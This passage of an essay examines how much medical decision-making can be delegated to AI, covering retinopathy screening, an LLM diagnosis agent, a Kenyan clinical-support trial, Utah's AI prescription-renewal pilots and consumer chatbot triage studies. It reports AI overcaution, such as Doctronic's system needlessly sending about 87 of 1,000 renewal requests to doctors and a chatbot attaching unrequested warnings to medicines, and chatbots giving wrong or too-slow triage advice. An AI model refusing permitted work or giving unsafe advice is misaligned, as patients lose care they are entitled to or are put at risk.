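Since 2018, the FDA has allowed an AI system called IDx-DR to diagnose diabetic retinopathy by itself. The disease damages the retina and can blind people with diabetes. Staff with little training photograph the patient's eyes at an ordinary clinic, and the result arrives within minutes. Patients who test positive go to an eye specialist. No doctor checks a negative result, so the manufacturer may be liable for a missed case. *Designing AI-augmented healthcare delivery systems for physician buy-in and patient acceptance* (Dai and Tayur, 2022) reports that IDx-DR has a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%.

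A sensitivity of 87%, which would be poor for clearing mammograms, is more acceptable in screening for diabetic retinopathy because most patients would otherwise have no test. *Using AI as Gatekeeper or Second Opinion* (Dai and Singh, 2024) reports that fewer than 15% of people with diabetes get the recommended yearly eye examination. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 people with diabetes have retinopathy. If 15% of the 1,000 see a specialist, even a perfect specialist will find only 15 cases. If all 1,000 have the AI test during a routine appointment, it will find 87 cases, with 81 false alarms.

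An immediate result may also make patients more likely to see the specialist. Dai and Tayur cite a study in which 95% of patients with a positive AI result booked a visit, compared with 49% of those whom a primary care doctor referred without an AI test. Dai and Singh cite a randomised trial in Rwanda, which found that AI screening with immediate results increased uptake of referrals by 30%.

### Gatekeeper or second opinion?

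IDx-DR is a gatekeeper, because patients see the specialist only if the AI finds something. Alternatively, the specialist could examine everyone first and use the AI as a second opinion. Dai and Singh model the choice between these two approaches, assuming that doctors anchor on the first result.

Suppose the AI says a patient has the disease and the specialist then finds nothing. Either the patient is healthy and the AI raised a false alarm, or the patient is ill and the specialist missed it. Let p be the probability of disease before any test, t the AI's specificity and s the specialist's sensitivity. In the model, the specialist's finding replaces the AI's with probability

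min{1, (1 − p)(1 − t) / [p(1 − s)]}

If the specialist first finds nothing and the AI then says the patient is ill, the fraction is inverted, so the same two opinions can lead to different diagnoses depending on who goes first. In an invented example, the AI has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, while the specialist has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. For a patient with a 5% risk, the diagnosis always follows the specialist's negative finding if the AI goes first, but it follows the AI's positive result about one time in ten if the specialist goes first.

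The table applies Dai and Singh's formulas to 1,000 patients in this example.

| Patients with the disease | No AI | AI as gatekeeper | AI as second opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 missed, 99 treated needlessly | 2.8 missed, 9.9 treated needlessly | 2.8 missed, 11.7 treated needlessly |
| 5% | 10 missed, 95 treated needlessly | 14 missed, 9.5 treated needlessly | 13.1 missed, 18.5 treated needlessly |
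| 60% | 120 missed, 40 treated needlessly | 96 missed, 28 treated needlessly | 44 missed, 52 treated needlessly |

If a missed diagnosis is 30 times as harmful as a needless treatment, using the AI as a gatekeeper is narrowly the best option when patients have a 1% risk of disease. It also saves specialists time, since only about 108 of the 1,000 patients need an appointment. At a 5% risk it is best not to use the AI, and at 60% it is best to use it for a second opinion. This matches Dai and Singh's general conclusion that gatekeeping suits low-risk patients, second opinions suit high-risk patients, and neither is worthwhile for some patients in between.

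The result at 5% is odd, because this AI is at least as good as the specialist on both measures. The problem comes from combining their opinions. When the disease is unlikely, the negative opinion usually prevails in a disagreement, so a second opinion adds another chance that a wrong "no" will decide the diagnosis. Dai and Singh do not include the AI deciding alone among their options. In this example, at 5%, it would miss 5 patients and treat 95 needlessly, a better result than any of the three arrangements in the table.

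The model assumes that the AI and the specialist make unrelated errors, which is often untrue. Dai and Singh also applied it to data on glaucoma patients. Where specialists often missed the disease and a miss was costly, using a highly sensitive AI as a second opinion cut expected costs by about 38% to 68% compared with no AI. Where specialists already had high sensitivity, using AI for everyone could make results worse. No trial has yet confirmed these calculations.

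### Open-ended diagnosis

Each of these devices analyzes one type of image, and most look for one disease. In an emergency department, the doctor first has to work out what is wrong. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) tested an LLM-based system called MIRA on this task. MIRA questions the patient, orders tests, makes a diagnosis and plans treatment inside a simulated hospital record system. The cases came from real patients' records at a Boston hospital, and a second LLM played each patient using the written history.

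MIRA correctly diagnosed 87.8% of 311 cases. Four board-certified physicians working on the same cases under the same conditions got 78.1% right, and a second group of six doctors, most of them still in training, got 71.1%. The gap was widest for pancreatitis, where MIRA scored 95.2% and the board-certified physicians scored 78.6%. Both did worse on pneumonia and urinary tract infections.

MIRA also ordered 51% of the blood tests that the real patients had received, while the board-certified physicians ordered 28%. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), said this extra information could itself explain the higher accuracy. That is possible, but choosing tests is part of making a diagnosis, and the physicians were free to order more. A better objection is that both had to choose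 from 246 separate blood tests instead of the usual panels, which probably hindered the physicians more than it hindered MIRA.

The simulated records also leave out much of what makes emergency diagnosis hard:

- Ferber and colleagues selected patients whose diagnosis on admission matched the one at discharge. This removed people whose first diagnosis was wrong, who are the patients a hospital most needs help with.
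- Every patient in the main comparison had one of eight conditions and had been admitted to hospital. In a separate test with 80 constructed cases, MIRA admitted everyone who needed it, but also 6 of 20 patients with a blood clot in the lung who could have gone home.
- The simulated patients answered more clearly than people in pain do. Somebody had also already examined them and written down the findings.

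Some cases may have been in the LLM's training data, although access to the records requires registration. On the other hand, MIRA used o1-preview for planning, which is now far out of date, so a current model would probably score higher.

Ferber and colleagues want physicians to approve such a system's recommendations, and Google has tried a form of physician review with AMIE. This would give the physician formal authority, but MIRA would have chosen the questions and tests and proposed the diagnosis, so the physician would have little independent information for challenging it.

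### Which diagnoses can hospitals delegate?

Screening for diabetic eye disease is the clearest case for delegation because the AI looks for one disease, specialists check its positive results, and the patient can be tested again a year later. Letting AI clear normal mammograms is promising, but programmes should first measure how many interval cancers occur in women whose scans were read only by the AI. A trial could randomly assign scans that the AI classifies as normal to be cleared without further review or read by a radiologist. Until then, programmes short of radiologists can follow MASAI, which cut reading by almost half while a human still looked at every scan.

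Delegating normal chest X-rays to AI requires more caution. A chest X-ray can show many diseases, and if the AI wrongly clears one, the patient may have no later screening where someone could find the mistake. Hospitals that delegate these X-rays should check a sample of the cleared ones and follow up the patients.

LLMs often do better than doctors at open-ended diagnosis on written and simulated cases. The argument for keeping a doctor in charge now rests on the lack of evidence from unselected patients rather than on doctors being more accurate. These patients include people with nothing seriously wrong and people whose illness looks like something else at first. A hospital could gather that evidence through the blind comparison that Amoei and colleagues propose, if it included every patient who came in.

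Reading a knee X-ray for wear is a narrow enough task to delegate to an AI if the hospital has tested the AI on its own patients. If the AI overstates the wear, a surgeon will look at the image before operating. If it wrongly reports a normal knee, the patient may never see a surgeon, so the hospital needs the strongest evidence that the AI's normal results are accurate.

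## Who should decide the treatment?

An AI that reads scans better than any doctor has a strong claim to make the diagnosis, but a much weaker one to choose the treatment. Several treatments can be medically reasonable, and the best one depends on what the patient values. Two doctors who recommend different treatments may therefore both be right, whereas if they disagree about what an X-ray shows, at least one of them is wrong.

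Early prostate cancer is a good example because it often grows so slowly that a man can reasonably choose between treatment now and regular tests to see whether it progresses. *Fifteen-Year Outcomes after Monitoring, Surgery, or Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* (Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues, 2023) followed 1,643 British men randomly assigned to monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. After about 15 years, prostate cancer had killed 3.1% of the monitoring group and 2.2% of the surgery group, a difference that could be due to chance. The cancer had spread in 9.4% and 4.7% of men in those groups, respectively. But surgery has lasting side effects. A companion paper, *Patient-Reported Outcomes 12 Years after Localized Prostate Cancer Treatment* (2023), reports that 24% of the surgery group were using pads for leaking urine, compared with 11% of the monitoring group.

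For every 1,000 men, surgery therefore meant about 47 fewer cases of spread and 130 more men using pads. If nothing else differed, surgery would be the better choice for a man who considers cancer that has spread more than about 2.8 times as bad as long-term leakage. Most men probably do. But surgery can also cause impotence, and its side effects start at once, while the cancer may take a decade to spread. An AI might predict a man's odds more precisely, but it could not tell from a scan how much he would mind the leakage.

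### Whose values does a ranking use?

To rank treatments, an AI system needs a goal, such as the longest expected survival, and the patient may have a different one. The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall raised this problem in *Computer knows best?* (2019), using the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked treatment options for cancer patients. She argued that if the value judgements behind a ranking are fixed and hidden, medicine risks going back to paternalism.

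A system that ranked prostate cancer treatments only by the risk of the cancer spreading would put surgery above monitoring for every man. A doctor reading the ranking might not realise that it gave no weight to urinary leakage, and the patient would be even less likely to know.

Ezio Di Nucci, a philosopher, replied in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* (2019) that the objection fails to distinguish advice from decisions. The doctor and patient can still choose the second option on the list. They therefore keep formal authority, but a system that frames the options can acquire real authority, as Park argues. For example, a patient who has just heard that the computer recommends surgery needs some confidence to ask for monitoring instead.

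McDougall proposed "value-flexible" AI as a remedy, which would ask patients about their goals and rank the treatment options accordingly. LLMs have made this far more practical than it was in 2019. They can discuss a patient's hopes and fears at length, while a busy doctor may have only ten minutes.

This answers the objection to fixed values, but a patient's values are hard to elicit. Patients often lack settled preferences about outcomes they have never experienced, as Bundorf and Polyakova point out, so the questions partly shape the answers. A system that described leakage in detail before it mentioned spread would probably get different weights from one that did the reverse. Showing patients how much the ranking depends on their answers would help. With the figures above, a man who considers spread 20 times as bad as leakage can be fairly confident about surgery, but one who considers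 it three times as bad should talk to somebody before he books the operation.

### Better treatment plans, similar results

In everyday primary care, most patients share the goal of getting better, but even then a better treatment plan may not make much difference to their health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the randomised trial that Ranji cites in his reply to Emanuel. The trial took place at 16 clinics that the private company Penda Health runs in and around Nairobi, Kenya. The clinicians were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. The researchers randomly assigned 52 of them to work with an assistant based on OpenAI's LLM GPT-4o and 51 to work without it. The assistant analysed the officers' notes as they typed and displayed advice, marked green, yellow or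 red, which they were free to ignore.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which group each patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without AI. These raw figures slightly favour the officers without AI, but at some clinics the two groups of officers saw very different numbers of patients. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the difference was not statistically significant. In absolute terms, the plausible range was from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The trial was designed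 to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

The physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With AI, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. But officers could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, so some of this improvement may have been only in the writing. The care they gave changed less, with no significant difference in how often they used antibiotics correctly for fever or started treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure.

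One reason may be that officers often didn't take the advice. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts, the most serious kind, and rated 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the physicians considered the officers' response justified in only 28%. The officers kept real authority over treatment and, if the physicians were right, often used it badly. The trial can't show how patients would have done if the AI had made the decisions.

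The outcome may also have been a poor measure of what the AI can do. About 60% of the patients had fevers or infections, many of which probably cleared up regardless of what the officer prescribed, and 14 days is too short to see the benefit of treating high blood pressure. The AI may help most in rare, serious cases. One officer told Michigan Public (2026) that without it she would have missed a baby's heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed. Detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients, according to an analysis that Agweyu and colleagues cite.

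*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study by Korom and colleagues of about 40,000 visits to Penda's clinics, found that clinicians with an almost identical tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Those results suggested a clearer effect on patients than the trial found. Still, the AI cost only four US cents per patient to run. If it prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, the trial's central estimate, each one would cost about $8 to prevent, excluding setup costs.

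### Prescription renewals in Utah

In Kenya, a clinician decided every treatment. Utah is testing whether an AI can take over the narrow decision of whether to renew a patient's prescription. The patient and doctor made the main value judgement when they chose the drug, and the patient has in effect confirmed it by asking for more. This makes a renewal much easier to delegate than a choice between surgery and monitoring.

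Utah law allows the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to waive rules temporarily so that companies can test AI. Its first agreement on prescription renewals, with the company Doctronic, took effect for patients in January 2026. The parties had signed the agreement in October 2025, although it is titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). It runs for 12 months from signing and can be extended once, by up to 12 months.

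The agreement lists 192 drugs, from vitamins and ibuprofen to antidepressants, birth control pills, heart drugs and blood thinners. The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a treatment plan. Controlled substances, which include many addictive drugs, are excluded. The Office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) reports that injectables, short-course antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring are excluded too. The knee patient's anti-inflammatory tablets would probably qualify, since the list includes naproxen and several similar drugs.

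A patient who wants a renewal goes through these steps:

1. Doctronic discloses who it is, that the patient is dealing with generative AI, how it will use the patient's data, and how to complain to the state. The patient must acknowledge this before continuing.
2. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI checks the details against Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions.
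3. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
4. The AI either approves the renewal or passes the request to a doctor with a Utah licence. It must do the latter if the case is complex, the information conflicts or something suggests a complication.

Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

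Doctors' involvement shrinks in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

The AI takes over the decision at the start of phase 2, when patients can receive a drug before a doctor has reviewed the request. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a looser second phase, in which Doctronic would check only 10% of cases.

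Press accounts also differ on how many renewals doctors would review in phase 1. Medical Economics (2026) reported 250 in each class of drugs, but the agreement specifies the first 250 patients overall. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* also describes the limit as 250 overall. The agreement sorts the drugs into nine classes, so 250 reviews per class would have totaled 2,250. With 250 patients and 192 drugs, doctors may review some drugs only once or not at all before the AI starts to renew them alone.

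A renewal that no doctor has reviewed may still carry a doctor's name, which gives that doctor formal authority but almost no real authority. The state agreed not to enforce certain professional rules against Doctronic's clinicians merely for being the "named prescriber" on renewals that rely on the AI, as long as they have no direct contact with the patient.

### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report them as percentages, which the table shows as numbers per 1,000 requests.

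| Result | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **720** |
| First doctor agreed | 655 |
| First doctor wanted more information, second doctor did not | 43 |
| Neither doctor was satisfied | 22 |
| **AI passed the request to a doctor** | **280** |
| Doctor agreed that this was appropriate | 193 |
| Doctor thought the AI was too cautious | 87 |

The first doctor therefore agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of two doctors agreed with 97%. The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor. A second doctor looked at a renewal only if the first had doubts, so the extra review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

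Doctronic was still in phase 1 seven months after the launch, so the results probably cover fewer than 250 patients. Even 250 requests would include only about 180 recommended renewals. The margin of error on the 91% would then be about four percentage points, and 180 renewals without a serious incident would be compatible with a true incident rate as high as one in 60.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, which gave them a conflict of interest. They judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered and could see its recommendation, which exposed them to automation bias. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This agreement would be stronger evidence if each doctor had questioned the patient separately, because two doctors who read the same AI-gathered history can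 both miss whatever the AI failed to ask. The state has begun an independent evaluation, which would be more informative if its doctors interviewed some of the patients before seeing the AI's recommendation.

Doctronic can also adjust how cautious the AI is. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That could spare some of the 87 patients per 1,000 who were sent to a doctor needlessly, but it might also produce more doubtful renewals. The state said it was in no hurry to reduce overcaution. Monthly sampling in phase 3 would be a weak check on such a change. If two doctors would both find 3% of the AI's renewals unsatisfactory, 1,000 renewals would include 30 doubtful ones. A sample of 5% to 10% would contain one to three of them on average.

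A doubtful renewal is not necessarily dangerous. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, about three months into the pilot the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreement cases as minor to moderate at most. The Office also acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

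### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on April 20 to complain that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter. They asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that a renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, check for side effects and interactions, and make sure the drug still works. Doctronic's proposal had promised to share its results with the board.

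The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, a doctor was still approving every renewal, and the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. It also describes the board's role as advisory and says the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

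Review of every renewal was a good reason not to suspend the pilot immediately, but that review ends with phase 1. It therefore did not answer the board's main worry, which was what the AI would do without a doctor. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, similarly objected in May that human review would become episodic. The American College of Physicians (2026) also urged the board to press for physician oversight.

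The Office made a better argument in its May memorandum, which compares the AI with how renewals usually happen. In many practices, a covering clinician works through a queue of requests and gives each one only a limited review. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's permission. The Office conceded that the comparison is imperfect, because a pharmacist may know the patient and because a full medical history matters most in long-term illness.

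The AI does not routinely see that history. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not whether their kidneys are failing, which a doctor would want to know before renewing the knee patient's naproxen. The Office considered requiring access to the patient's health record or a free video visit with a clinician. It recommended that Doctronic offer both but let patients decline. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict rule could shut them out. These patients have the most to gain from easy renewals, but they are also the least likely to have had a recent kidney test.

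The memorandum also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and adding checks for other drugs. Patients on certain blood thinners would have to answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, see a doctor after about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file. These proposals are hard to reconcile with the Office's claim that the list already excluded drugs that need routine monitoring, and they suggest that the board's concerns had some basis. The state later reported that it had removed one drug, presumably flecainide.

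Relations have since improved. At a June meeting, recorded in the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), one member complained that the discussion had started with how to do this instead of whether to, but the board also discussed forming a working group with the Office. Fierce Healthcare reports that the group now exists. The state has also asked the board to help evaluate about 40 proposals for new pilots.

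### From renewals to first prescriptions

On October 5, 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

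Nolla's AI decides more than Doctronic's, because it selects the treatment, yet doctors check fewer of its patients in advance. The lower stakes may justify this, since a patient can stop using a cream that irritates the skin. The short list of treatments limits both the danger and the patient's choice, so someone needs to tell patients who might prefer tablets or no treatment about those options.

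Another 12-month pilot, with Legion Health, covers maintenance drugs for mental health. The Utah Department of Commerce justifies the pilot by citing a shortage of mental health care that leaves up to 500,000 residents without adequate access. By October 9, Utah also had a pilot with the company August AI, and two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had joined the state's experiment (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

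The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that, in July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. But the published results all come from phase 1, so they provide no direct evidence about how patients fare when the AI renews prescriptions alone.

### Insulin dosing within a clinician's limits

The insulin trial among Emanuel's examples divided authority differently. Many people with type 2 diabetes take a daily dose of long-acting insulin, which they have to adjust in small steps until their blood sugar reaches a target. Too little insulin leaves it high, and too much can make it dangerously low. Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management Among Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, gave 16 of 32 patients a voice assistant for eight weeks. The assistant asked for the patient's readings,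 applied a clinician's prescribed rules for changing the dose, and told the patient how much to take. Of these 16 patients, 13 achieved good control of their blood sugar, compared with 4 of the 16 under standard care.

The trial was small, and the assistant's advantage probably came more from frequent contact than from better judgement. A nurse who phoned patients every day and applied the same rules might have done as well, at much greater cost. The company UpDoc uses the same basic arrangement, in which a clinician sets the limits and the AI adjusts insulin within them.

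An AI that changes insulin doses has less authority in one respect than one that only renews prescriptions, even though it sounds more autonomous. A clinician responsible for that patient has already chosen the target and the limits, while Doctronic's AI follows general rules that the company and the state wrote for everyone. The target can therefore reflect the patient's values. For example, an 85-year-old who lives alone may fear collapsing at night more than complications in 15 years, and can agree on a looser target with the clinician before the AI starts. Insulin patients also measure their own blood sugar, so they can notice a wrong dose within days, whereas somebody taking a blood thinner may notice nothing until they bleed.

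Renewals could work in a similar way. When the knee patient's doctor first prescribes naproxen, the doctor and patient could agree that an AI may renew it three times, that it must check that a kidney test is normal before the second renewal, and that it must send the patient back to the doctor if the pain gets worse. The AI would save the doctor most of the work of renewing the prescription, and the limits would come from someone who had examined the patient.

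## What should patients decide, and what must they be told?

The 85-year-old who agrees to a looser insulin target can discuss it with a clinician, but many people now settle health questions with only a chatbot. Riddle (2026) reports in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* that, according to OpenAI, more than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT about health. Adults have always had the right to decide whether a headache needs a doctor, and they keep that formal authority when they consult a chatbot. But the chatbot can acquire real authority over the decision, and no professional sees the case.

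### Deciding alone with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well people decide with this kind of help. They gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors and asked what condition might explain the symptoms and what to do next, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. Some participants, chosen at random, used one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The others used any source they liked, mostly Google.

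When given the full scenarios directly, the LLMs identified the condition in 94.9% of cases and the right next step in 56.3%. People using the same LLMs identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right next step in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better at either task than people without an LLM.

The gap of 60 percentage points in identifying conditions attracted most of the attention, but the next step matters more to the patient. Someone with gallstones who goes to hospital does not need to know what they are called. Even without a human involved, the LLMs recommended the wrong next step in about 44% of cases, so participants who passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly would still have gone wrong that often.

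About half of the mistakes seemed to start with what participants typed, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). One participant mentioned severe stomach pains but not where they were or how often they came, and the chatbot suggested indigestion instead of gallstones. Two others had the same scenario, with a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One called the headache "terrible", and GPT-4o recommended painkillers and a dark room, whereas a doctor would have asked how the headache started. The other wrote that it had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o told them to go to the emergency room.

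The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that the LLMs also sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information (Nature Asia, 2026). Answers often mixed good and bad advice, which users struggled to tell apart (University of Oxford, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, 2026). Most patients have little to check the advice against. In an experiment described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, medical students deferred to wrong AI advice noticeably more than experienced doctors did. One of the researchers suggested that experts test an AI's explanation against what they know, while other people may be persuaded partly by the explanation itself.

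Standard tests of medical AI miss this problem because somebody has already chosen the relevant facts and put them in order. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the missing work the "preformulation gap". Doctors close it by taking a history, which is a large part of diagnosis. In a 1975 study that the paper cites, doctors reached the diagnosis they finally accepted from the referral letter and the history alone in 66 of 80 new patients.

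The participants in the trial by Bean and colleagues were not ill, and people in real pain may describe it better, or worse if they are frightened. The models are also long out of date. OpenAI told reporters that it had retired the version tested and that its current models were about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question.

### Do newer systems do better?

Having the AI ask the questions does help. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to describe their own symptoms to one of five versions of a Google chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation. The other four interviewed the user first, two with the standard questions that doctors learn and two with questions the AI chose. All four were more accurate than the user-led version, by 28% on average, and the two kinds of questions did not differ significantly in accuracy.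 A diagnosis counted as accurate if the AI's five most likely diagnoses included the one the participant said a clinician had given them.

The AI's lists were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations, although the doctors could not ask their own questions. Breda and colleagues did not measure what users did with the AI's lists.

Judging urgency seems to be harder than naming the disease. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 cases and ran each in 16 variations. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, the tool recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department at once.

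That is the source of the widely reported figure that it underestimates 52% of emergencies, but the 64 responses came from only four cases about two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. ChatGPT Health made no such mistake in a further 128 responses about strokes and other textbook emergencies. Its inconsistent response to a 27-year-old who said he had thought about taking a lot of pills is harder to dismiss. A banner offering crisis help appeared in all 16 variations of the case, but in none when the case also included normal blood results.

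Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the basic versions of the 60 cases through six general-purpose models. The models gave an acceptable answer 81.8% of the time, about the same as ChatGPT Health on those versions. On the four emergencies, they underestimated the urgency in 17% of responses when they had to pick a lettered option, as in the original test, and in 50% when they replied in their own words to a message written as a patient might write it. However, in every one of those failures the model advised seeing a doctor the same day, which the scoring treated as "within 24 to 48 hours". This is a smaller error than the label suggests, but same-day care is still too slow for someone struggling to breathe.

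More recent models still make such errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) compared three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes advised less urgent care than patients needed. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) found that even strong models changed their recommendations in response to clinically irrelevant changes in wording.

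None of these newer tests measured what a person decided after the conversation, so they cannot show whether the gap Bean and colleagues found has closed. Repeating that trial with current models would show whether it has. In the meantime, Adam Rodman advises people not to use LLMs to judge an emergency. He told Riddle that a good time to use one is just before or after seeing a doctor.

### Arriving at the doctor with AI advice

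Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, tested what happens when patients follow that suggestion. They ran the experiment in June 2025 at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, where a consultation lasts about nine minutes. They randomly chose 117 of 179 doctors to include without the doctors' knowledge. A random half of the patients who booked online with those doctors received a link to an LLM-based chatbot, on average about a day before the appointment. The other 62 doctors saw no patients with a link. By comparing the two groups of doctors, the researchers found that those who saw patients with a link did not change how they treated their other patients.

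Patients used the chatbot before 17% of the visits for which they had a link to it. Most described their symptoms and asked what was causing them, but the chatbot often brought up treatment unprompted. Patients mentioned ordinary medicines in 11% of exchanges, and the chatbot did so in 59%. It added warnings to 70% of its mentions of ordinary medicines, compared with 88% for antibiotics and 91% for traditional Chinese medicine. When it mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without reservation 94.5% of the time.

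The doctors' decisions moved in the same direction as the advice. The table gives changes in the share of visits, in percentage points.

| Outcome of the visit | Effect of offering the chatbot | Estimated effect of using it |
|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | −4.6 | −27 |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | −2.2 | −13 |
| Antibiotics | −1.5 | −9 |
| Any diagnostic test | +2.7 | +16 |
| Return visit within two weeks | −1.2 (borderline) | −7 |

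The last column assumes that the offer changed nothing for patients who ignored it. A fall of 27 points is surprisingly large for conversations that averaged little more than one message and one reply, so the true effect may well be smaller. Total spending did not change significantly.

Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to developers' fear of liability. A developer might be sued over a bad drug recommendation, while the patient or the health system pays for an unnecessary test. When the researchers gave the patients' first messages to six well-known LLMs, all six favoured tests over medicines. But when the models mentioned a medicine, they recommended it without a warning between 10% and 56% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers argue that medical evidence alone would not produce such a wide range. That is a good argument that developers' choices affect how cautious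 a model is, but it doesn't show that this chatbot was too cautious. Overprescribing is common in China, and the fall in traditional medicine was concentrated among doctors who had prescribed it most.

Park's "stacked delegation" can therefore reach a consultation through the patient's phone, even if the hospital has bought no AI. The doctor and patient formally choose the treatment, but a vendor's policy on warnings has already influenced what the patient asks for. The effects were concentrated among doctors who said they were open to patients' own research and largely absent among those who thought patients should strictly follow orders. Shared decision-making requires doctors of the first kind, but a chatbot's bias also has the most effect through them.

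The chatbot may also have strained the relationship between doctors and patients. Among survey respondents, 84.5% of patients with a link intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with 90% without one, and slightly fewer were very satisfied with the visit. But only 13% of patients answered the survey, and the hospital's records show no difference in how many bought their medicines or completed their tests. Doctors whose patients had access tended to report clearer descriptions of symptoms but less compliance. Chen and colleagues regard the fall in compliance as ambiguous, which seems right, because a patient who declines an unnecessary antibiotic after reading about it is using the right to refuse well.

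The experiment cannot fully separate what patients asked for from how doctors reacted to them. A trial registered for 2026 may help, because it sends trained actors to doctors with diagnostic suggestions from an AI (Miao and Wang, 2025, *The Impact of AI on Professional Decision-Making*).

A chatbot can also prepare patients for a visit by helping them work out what to ask. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of chatbot built on the same Google LLM. One only answered health questions, while the other asked about the patient's situation, explained what to expect and drew up a list of questions for the doctor. After using the second kind, 73.8% of respondents felt prepared, compared with 57.0% after the first, and 81.4% felt confident about what to ask, compared with 67.1%.

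These are feelings reported after about half of the conversations, and everyone in the study used some form of AI. The patients' ratings did not correlate significantly with those of doctors who reviewed the conversations, so feeling prepared is weak evidence of being well prepared. Still, a list of questions leaves more to be decided in the consultation than a warning against a drug does.

### Does consent have to mention the AI?

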